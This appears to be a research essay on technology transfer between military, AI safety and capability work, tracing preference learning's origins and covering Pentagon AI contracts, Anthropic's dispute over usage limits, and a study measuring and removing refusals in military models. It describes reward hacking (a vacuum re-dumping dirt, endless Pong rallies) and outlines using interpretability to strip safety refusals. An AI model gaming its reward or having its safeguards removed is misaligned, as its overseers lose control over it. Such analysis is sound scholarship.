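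Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead used changes in national defence budgets that followed wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They predicted each industry's funding by combining the national change with the industry's usual share. Aerospace depends heavily on defence money and textiles hardly at all, so when the defence budget rises after an attack, predicted funding rises far more for aerospace. That increase has little to do with the industry's commercial prospects. They applied this method to 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and to French firms between 1980 and 2015.

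A 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised private R&D by 5% to 6%. In American aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 generated an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private spending. Across the United States, private R&D was an estimated $85 billion higher than it would have been without defence R&D. Private R&D spending also rose in the same industry in other countries.

This is the strongest evidence here of a counterfactual effect, but it does not measure spin-off. Companies sometimes spend more on research to win the next government contract, and that would count as extra private R&D even if no civilian ever used the results. Moretti and colleagues also caution that they did not compare defence R&D with other public research, so the same money spent on civilian science might have had an equal or larger effect.

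In their account, public money is likely to displace private research when the supply of specialists is fixed, because it only moves the same people from one project to another. If few people have the training to do AI safety research, a defence grant could change what they work on without adding much to the total amount of research. A grant that pays for a shared laboratory or trains newcomers could instead lead others to spend more.

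### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

The closest thing to a patent study of this kind covers computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; later version published in Nature, 2025) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 later patents that cited them. It counted a patent as a surveillance patent if the text contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% for the 1990s to 79% for the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold.

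The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 of the patents closely. They found that 90% of these documents described technology for extracting data about people, and 68% concerned human bodies or body parts. Some of the language hid this, as when one paper defined "objects" to include parts of the human body as well as things.

The close reading is persuasive evidence of what the field works on. The rise from 50% to 79% is harder to interpret, because a paper qualifies if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. If 30% of patents contained one, a paper cited by one patent would have a 30% chance of qualifying, and a paper cited by four would have a 76% chance. The share would therefore rise if recent papers were each cited by more patents, even if those patents were no more likely than before to concern surveillance. The figures also lack a baseline, such as how often the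 listed words appear in imaging patents that cite no research from the conference.

The study shows that surveillance patents often cite research presented as general-purpose, from both universities and companies. It only traces papers into later patents, so it could not have found that computer vision draws on surveillance work. A patent's citation of a paper also doesn't prove that anyone built the system, and surveillance is not always military.

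*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. It found documented military ties for 29% of them and surveillance ties for another 15%. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not advertise them. These figures describe the sponsors' business as a whole, not how they used the research, and without a similar count for technology companies in general, it is hard to know whether the combined 44% is unusual.

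One of their cases is close to AI safety. In 2020 a conference workshop ran a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour, and 151 participants made more than 1,800 submissions. The prize money came from AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company whose systems the Israeli authorities use in the occupied Palestinian territories. AnyVision also helped to label the images. Face recognition tends to be less accurate for people who aren't white, so a company that monitors Arab communities has a commercial reason to want the bias removed. Money and labelled data clearly passed from a surveillance company to fairness research. Garcia and Katirai think AnyVision also benefited from the research, but sponsorship alone does not show that it used any of the entries.

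### What a citation study of AI safety research would need

None of these studies sampled AI safety research. A study that did would first have to sort AI papers into safety, capability and military work by the aims their authors stated at the time. At least two people should label each paper independently, with a separate category for papers with more than one aim.

The researchers would then count citations in every direction and compare the counts with those in a shuffled version of the data. To shuffle the data, a computer reassigns citations at random among papers of similar date and topic, while keeping the number each paper makes and receives the same. This corrects for the size of each field and for differences in how many references papers include. The published defence figures don't allow this correction.

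Correcting for field size could reverse the impression that raw shares give. Suppose safety papers make up 2% of the AI literature and capability papers the other 98%. If 4% of the references in capability papers were to safety work, that small share would still be twice what chance would produce. If 80% of the references in safety papers were to capability work, that would be below the 98% expected by chance, even though safety research would look heavily dependent on capability research.

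Someone would also have to read a sample of the citations to separate authors who used a method from those who only mentioned it. The study should report results with and without the mixed papers and the most-cited ones, since a few papers could dominate the totals, as Raytheon and Rheinmetall did among the defence firms. Armed forces publish little about the systems they use, so studying them would mean relying heavily on contracts and software records.

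### What favours each direction, and whether it holds for AI

A large civilian market favours spin-on, because the companies serving it produce most of the technology that armed forces can borrow. Caviggioli and colleagues found that IBM, Samsung and Microsoft owned the largest numbers of civilian inventions that defence patents later cited. Firms that specialise in defence have less reason to look for civilian customers. Mowery found that the American firms with the highest share of military revenue tended to specialise in military markets. The same pattern applies well to AI models, which companies build mainly for civilian customers and which armies and safety researchers can then use. Few safety techniques have a market of their own, and they spread commercially if they help to sell something else, so the pattern is a poorer guide to them.

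Absorptive capacity probably matters at least as much in AI as in weapons manufacturing, but it affects transfer from safety to capability work differently from transfer between civilian and military work. A safety team and a product team at the same company can share code, staff and computers, so a technique can pass from safety to capability work within weeks without a formal transfer. Sharing an employer is not always enough, since Boeing and the European group EADS kept their military and civilian divisions apart. An army with few AI engineers will struggle to turn a research paper into a working system. It is more likely to buy a finished product that already contains the technique, and a citation count would miss that route.

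In *Dual use inventions*, Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues (2022) studied 63,615 military inventions filed between 2002 and 2012 and found that later civilian patents had cited 42% of them. The share was only 26.3% in the technical field that includes weapons and ammunition, but 64.1% in electrical engineering. This is the clearest evidence that civilian patents draw more on military technology that is further from weapons. Military inventions that spanned more technical areas were also more likely to find a civilian use. Citations in the other direction followed a similar pattern in the 2020 data, where defence patents had cited 3.6% of civilian telecommunications inventions but only 0.3% of those in food chemistry.

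Preference learning, interpretability and evaluations are not tied to any particular weapon, and they apply to many kinds of model. The patent evidence suggests that such techniques should pass easily between military and civilian use, in both directions. The comparison is weaker once an army adapts a technique to its own needs. A test of whether a model can identify a particular type of tank has little use outside defence, even if a civilian laboratory developed the general method for designing such tests.

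The share of military inventions that civilian patents cite also varies by country, perhaps because governments organise military research differently. In the 2022 study, civilian patents had cited 64.7% of the military inventions first filed in the United States but only 5.0% of those first filed in Russia, where military and civilian research have traditionally been separate. Differences in how often each country's patents are cited overall may explain part of that gap.

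Secrecy slows spin-off much more than spin-on, because civilians cannot build on work they never see, while a military laboratory can read the open literature. This matters to AI safety researchers because an army can use their published methods without giving anything back. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that published papers leave out classified work and unpublished industry research, so a citation count would miss much of this uptake.

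## Preference learning: where it came from and what it did for commercial AI

Patent and citation counts are too coarse to trace a single technique. The main papers behind preference learning are few enough to read one by one, along with their funding acknowledgements.

Preference learning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well when someone can write a rule for the reward, such as the score in a video game, but for many tasks nobody can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,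 Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people's judgements instead.

### How the method works

The first step in preference learning is to collect comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the better clip, marked the two as equal, or said they could not tell. Each judgement took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

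The second step is to fit the reward model, which gives every output a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the judgements:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 50% when the scores are the same and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the result.

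Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of about 73% that a person prefers A. Training measures the error as −ln(P), where P is the chance the model gave the choice the person made. If the person picks A, the error is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the error. After a vote for A, a small adjustment might raise A to 1.63 and lower B to 0.37, which raises the predicted chance to 78%. Because one network produces all the scores, the scores of similar answers change too.

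People also make careless mistakes, even when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one judgement in ten was random, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

In the third step, reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only an approximation, so the model in training may find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program changes.

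Developers of language models added another safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the request, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

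If the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and their scores are again 1.5 and 0.5, a β of 0.5 raises A's share to 65%. A stronger penalty, with β at 2, raises it only to 29%.

### Who paid for the ancestors, and why

The formula in the second step is much older than AI safety. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Bradley wrote in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for ranking chess players. Bradley himself was interested in food tasting, where tasters tire quickly and find it easier to choose between two samples than to score many.

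One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted model gives the second version a "worth" of 0.519 and the first a worth of 0.108. The second's estimated chance of winning is its worth divided by the sum of both, which is 83%. The logarithms of the worths correspond to the scores above. Tasters never compared the third version with the fourth, but they compared both with the other two, so the model can estimate that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time. A reward model has to make the same kind of estimate for answers that nobody has judged.

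In another example, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the pork from one diet in only 1 of 10 comparisons, while the second chose it in 7 of 10. A statistical test on the pooled data found no clear difference between the three diets. Reward models inherited this weakness, and one fitted to the pooled votes of people who disagree will also obscure their differing preferences.

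The US military funded some of this work early on. Bradley credits research sponsored by the Navy's Office of Naval Research for much of the chapter's material. Bradley also worked under a contract with the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Agricultural Economics for *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). But Zermelo had the basic formula before either agency was involved, so the Navy's money can't have been necessary for it.

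A second line of work tried to learn goals from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presented ways to infer the reward an expert seems to be pursuing from what the expert does. They wanted to help machines learn skills and scientists explain natural behaviour. Apprenticeship learning followed in 2004, with money from DARPA through a Department of the Interior contract. It used the inferred reward to train a program that performed about as well as the expert. In one experiment, a researcher drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The program copied careful driving and, just as readily, a style that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible.

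Safety researchers later took up this line of work for their own reasons. Owain Evans and a co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum, say that inverse reinforcement learning attracted interest as a way for AI to learn human values, and name Russell as its most notable advocate. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* stresses how similar its writer's own proposal is to the 2004 method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, made the safety aim explicit, writing that a system should "pose no unwarranted risks" and should align its values with those of the people around it.

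"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) identified two problems with having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee should not come to want coffee itself. And an expert working efficiently is often a poor teacher, because a learner needs to see the backup supplies and what to do when something goes wrong. The paper proposed a game in which the human and the robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows at first what it is. It described apprenticeship learning as a special case of this game and proved that expert demonstration is not, in general, the best way to teach. Pieter Abbeel helped develop both the game and the 2004 apprenticeship learning method.

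A third line of research let people rate a program's behaviour directly. In TAMER, from 2009, a person watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learned to predict the person's reactions and chose the move with the best predicted reaction. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines. A National Science Foundation fellowship and a DARPA programme called Bootstrap Learning supported the work, which aimed to speed up learning and to provide a method that people without programming skills could use.

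Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER but say that it dealt with much simpler settings. They identify other earlier work as closer to their own. Their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012). They added scale, claiming to give the first evidence that such methods could work economically with the large neural networks of the time.

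Christiano and colleagues did, however, use one tool that the military had helped to pay for. For the simulated robots, the third step used an algorithm from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which limits how far a program's behaviour can change in each round of training. That paper's acknowledgements list the Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Army Research Office. This is a real transfer, but it probably wasn't decisive. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm would do, and they used a different one for the Atari games.

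"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" thanks OpenAI and DeepMind, where its developers worked, and names no defence funder in its acknowledgements. Its introduction cites worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and says that communicating real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. It also says that the method could "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The developers had a safety aim, but they also expected the work to be useful.

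The Army's best-known contribution came afterwards, when *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to deep neural networks. Three of the four researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. The fourth, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, had helped create the original TAMER. Stone's research group received money from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, as well as Intel and the National Science Foundation.

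Warnell and colleagues wanted to train machines quickly on ordinary hardware, and did not present their work as safety research. They had nine people each spend 15 minutes training a program to play Atari bowling, a game in which leading methods had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. The programs overtook the trainers' average score after about seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than the person who had trained them.

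Deep TAMER cites the paper by Christiano and colleagues and appeared about three months after it, so it cannot be an ancestor of that paper. It is also not good evidence that the Army took its method from safety researchers, because Warnell and colleagues mention the earlier paper mainly to explain how their method differs. Deep TAMER used live marks instead of comparisons, needed no simulator running in the background, and learned from a few thousand time steps instead of about ten million. The link therefore counts as a citation, not an adoption, on the scale used for these records.

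| Work | Defence money | Stated safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons (1929, 1952) | Navy, for much of Bradley's work but not Zermelo's | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Not established | No |
| Apprenticeship learning (2004) | DARPA | No |
| TAMER (2009) | DARPA, in part | No |
| *Trust Region Policy Optimization* | Navy, DARPA and Army, in part | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Not established | Yes |
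| Christiano and colleagues | None acknowledged | Yes, along with wider usefulness |
| Warnell and colleagues | Army laboratory staff; arms makers among the university group's funders | No |

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 results showed that the method could produce capable programs cheaply. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. On one task they did better than robots trained on the same number of perfect computer-generated judgements, because the contractors making the comparisons had favoured robots that stood upright. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. The most striking result was a backflip, which had no obvious reward function and took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36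 for labour at the US minimum wage.

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to language models, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT study. They started with GPT-3, which had no preference training, and trained it to imitate answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. The algorithm for this step was PPO, which OpenAI had developed as a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization, so the commercial work drew slightly on the earlier defence-funded research.

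People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with similar methods.

ChatGPT clearly deployed preference learning, but it's harder to say how much of its success came from it, because the product also had a newer underlying model and a free chat page that anyone could use. Even in the InstructGPT study, some of the improvement came from training the model to imitate answers written by contractors, which doesn't involve comparisons.

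### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

Preference learning made ChatGPT more useful, which counts as a capability gain. People who worry about dangerous AI still argue over whether it also added abilities or only made existing ones easier to use. In either case, safety researchers gave companies a better product, but if preference learning added abilities, they also helped to build the more powerful systems that many of them fear.

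The InstructGPT figures mostly support the first reading. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of the task. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the ability. The reinforcement learning also took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The trained models did worse on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of the original training text back into the training.

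Training with the drift penalty only reweights answers the starting model could already give, but the result can be hard to call "existing ability" in any useful sense. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. An answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible, but language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, and the multiplier can be enormous. With β at 0.1, an answer that starts at odds of one in a million and scores two points above all the alternatives ends up with odds of about 485 to 1 in its favour. A user of the starting model would almost certainly never have seen that answer.

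The case that preference learning adds ability is strongest outside language. The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people's judgements of its attempts. Rosenblatt (2025) argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that alignment research often improves the performance of language models, and quotes Anthropic's 2022 statement that its alignment work enhanced the capabilities of large models. Rosenblatt's company does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

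The ten recent papers that Rosenblatt lists as evidence also give mixed support. One does use preferences to improve the accuracy of answers that draw on retrieved documents. Another trains models on whether each step of a mathematical argument is correct, rather than on preferences, and a third improves planning without training the model at all. A fourth offers a remedy for the "alignment tax", the ability that a model loses when developers train it on preferences, so it is evidence that such training does not always help.

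Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* treats alignment as a type of capability. Most people who adopted RLHF used it as its inventors intended, to get complicated human preferences into a model. Steiner worries less about research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that opens up entirely new capabilities, and gives AutoGPT as a possible example. AutoGPT splits a job into smaller tasks and hands them to a GPT model, so it works only if the model reliably does what it is told.

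Training a model to follow instructions may add nothing to its knowledge, but it lets engineers build things they could not have built with the earlier model. For the language models of 2022, the evidence suggests that preference learning mainly made existing abilities usable, and that this usability then helped give larger systems new abilities. How much sooner those systems arrived as a result is a separate question.

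### What is left of it in frontier training

In February 2025 Rosenblatt wrote that the major laboratories all used RLHF, or a version in which an AI model does the judging, because competition required it and not necessarily because they cared about alignment. By then, rewards based on automatic checks were becoming more important. A computer can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a program passes its tests, and give a reward of one or zero without relying on anyone's opinion.

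The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such recipe in detail in its R1 report of January 2025. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and the model learned to reason at length without preference data. The released R1 went through more training stages. Automatic checks still supplied the reward for mathematics, code and logic, while reward models trained on preferences covered helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation.

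Companies rarely publish enough about their best models to estimate what percentage of their progress in 2025 or 2026 came from preference learning. The published training methods suggest that its role depends on the task. Where an answer is clearly right or wrong, training relies mostly on automatic checks, which account for much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Preferences still shape tone, writing, helpfulness and refusals, where no such check exists, though AI judges using written criteria now make many of the comparisons that people once made.

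This limits how much we can credit to safety research or blame on it. Rewarding a model for passing software tests does not draw on the reward model that Christiano and colleagues introduced, although the reinforcement learning that follows may be much the same. A laboratory that lost access to preference learning today would probably have a worse assistant, but its models could still learn to solve hard problems.

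### The record so far

The first row below is the best-supported transfer from safety to capability. Steiner says that Christiano worked on the method for alignment before researchers seeking profit did. The other rows concern transfer from military research to safety, and all depend on classifying work by its funder, because none of the military-funded researchers stated a safety aim.

| What moved | Giver and recipient | Origin by aim | Origin by funder | Flow | Highest rung shown | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
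|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning for large neural networks | Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, to OpenAI's language models | Safety, with wider use in mind | AI companies | Safety to capability by aim; within AI companies by funder | Deployed | Christiano and colleagues; the InstructGPT study; ChatGPT | Whether product teams would soon have found it themselves |
| Trust region policy optimization | Academic researchers, to Christiano and colleagues | General reinforcement learning | Navy, DARPA and Army, in part | Military to safety by funder | Adopted | Acknowledgements; the 2017 account of methods | What the funders wanted from the work |
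| Apprenticeship learning | Academic researchers, to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Teaching machines skills | DARPA | Military to safety by funder | Adopted | Acknowledgements; the 2016 analysis; a shared researcher | Know-how that passed in person |
| TAMER | Academic researchers, to Christiano and colleagues | Faster and easier training | DARPA, in part | None shown | Cited | Acknowledgements; the 2017 discussion of earlier work | Influence that the citation does not describe |

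## How armed forces buy and alter models trained on human preferences

Armed forces can buy a finished model and so benefit from preference learning without doing any themselves. A company trains a model to follow instructions and decline some requests, sells it to civilians, and then offers the military the same model or an altered version. The best evidence comes from the United States, where two lawsuits have made contracts and emails public and a company that makes models for soldiers has published its tests.

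### The July 2025 agreements

The July 2025 agreements, worth up to $200 million each, committed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", as The Intercept reported in September 2026. The purposes ranged from logistics to warfighting.

The four companies were to give the Pentagon briefings, risk forecasts, access to their best language models, and comments on its plans for adopting the models. Their engineers and policy staff would join the military in tabletop exercises, which play out a scenario as a game. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

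According to the contracts, the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" that could help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. Safety teams make similar forecasts when they decide whether a model is fit to release, so some of this work may have begun as safety research even though the Pentagon's purpose is military.

In return, the companies could receive military benchmark datasets, threat briefings and the Pentagon's plans for future adoption. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Since the aim was to make models better at military work, the datasets look more like help for capability research than for safety research. Later amendments added work to the agreements, but the government blacked out the descriptions of that work.

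### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A disputed version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI was to deliver. It defines these as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept, a separate document signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

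OpenAI says the clause came from an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed the document as the signed contract withdrew that confirmation after the newspaper contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, a narrower denial than the company's.

Neither side had produced the correct text when the newspaper published its report. In the amendment of 27 February 2026, the government redacted everything under the heading for the Mission Models. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

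Even OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. The request is understandable, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

### Anthropic's government models

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product. The order, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon.

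The order describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude, some of which Claude Gov shares. Anthropic uses alignment techniques in training to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Anthropic also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers must also accept a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

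Claude Gov has a weaker safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon is also looser than the commercial one and permits offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

An incident in 2025 suggests that the commercial and government models themselves also behave differently. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. According to the order, this happened because the agency was using the commercial model instead of a specially tailored Claude Gov model. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The order does not explain how Anthropic tailors Claude Gov, so it is unclear whether preference learning accounts for the difference.

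### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic held that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", so they rested partly on the kind of knowledge that safety research produces. They also rested on principle, since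 Anthropic said that giving them up would erode the purpose it was founded for.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

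Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable a model or change its behaviour during military operations, and accused the company of growing hostility in the press. He also said Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later explained that company leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to one of the two limits.

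On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

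That ruling did not settle the matter, because Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and a different court reviews designations under that Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this second designation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court saw "ample support" for the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

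One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's competitors reached agreements with the Pentagon, and OpenAI announced a deal for its classified network within hours of the break with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the contract rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said that it would keep control by running the models only on cloud networks and having its own security-cleared staff work with the government.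 The Intercept, however, reads the contract as allowing any use that the government considers legal.

Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports that Fudan University summarises. The agreement contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

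These disputes were about contracts, but the court order shows that a contract can do little to stop a forbidden use as it happens. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its policy. Claude Gov's safeguard cannot intervene either, so only the model's own training could stop such a use. A military buyer that wants no outside veto therefore has good reason to care about what the model is trained to refuse.

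### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure the problem. They all work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general models serve soldiers badly.

US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. They aimed for questions that were realistic, common and likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model sorted the replies with such phrases, separating flat refusals from deflections, in which a model changes the subject or answers only in generalities, and from cases where the model lacked the knowledge to answer.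 Blank replies had their own category because they probably came from a filter outside the model.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (highest public model) | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (lowest public model) | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
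| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so a soldier would meet fewer refusals in ordinary work. The researchers also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7% of those and GPT-5 Nano answered 15.2%. An "answer" did not have to be correct, and a vague reply would count as one if it avoided all the telltale phrases. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers had not yet compared the judge with human labels. Even so, measurement error is unlikely to explain the wide gap between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Nano.

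*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made its model by taking gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released to the public, and training it further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. In most comparisons on military knowledge, the new model did about as well as the much larger GPT-5, or better. But it answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the civilian original.

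OpenAI's safety training therefore persisted after EdgeRunner trained the model on a large amount of military material. This may be because EdgeRunner was trying to add knowledge, not change behaviour, and got the best results from very small adjustments at each step. EdgeRunner Medium, built on a model from the French developer Mistral, answered far more of the questions. The study did not test Mistral's original model, so the difference may come from lighter safety training at Mistral or from EdgeRunner's own work.

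The company also used published interpretability research to remove refusals from its finished 20B model. Raising the answer rate to 69.5% reduced performance on other military tasks by about 2% on average, while raising it to 93% reduced performance by about 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the long-term solution is to design a military model from scratch, without the safety data that makes models refuse. They would keep many other protections, such as those against harassment, deception and exposing personal information, and leave out only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

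The study relied on safety research for much of its method. Its tests ran on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers used tests from a companion library, including one on common misconceptions, to check whether the altered model had lost general ability. The judge's developers had trained it partly with direct preference optimization, a form of preference learning that needs no separate reward model.

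Inspect is an especially clear case of transfer from safety research to military use. A safety institute wrote the software, and a military supplier used it to measure the refusals it wanted to eliminate.

### Models that help to identify targets

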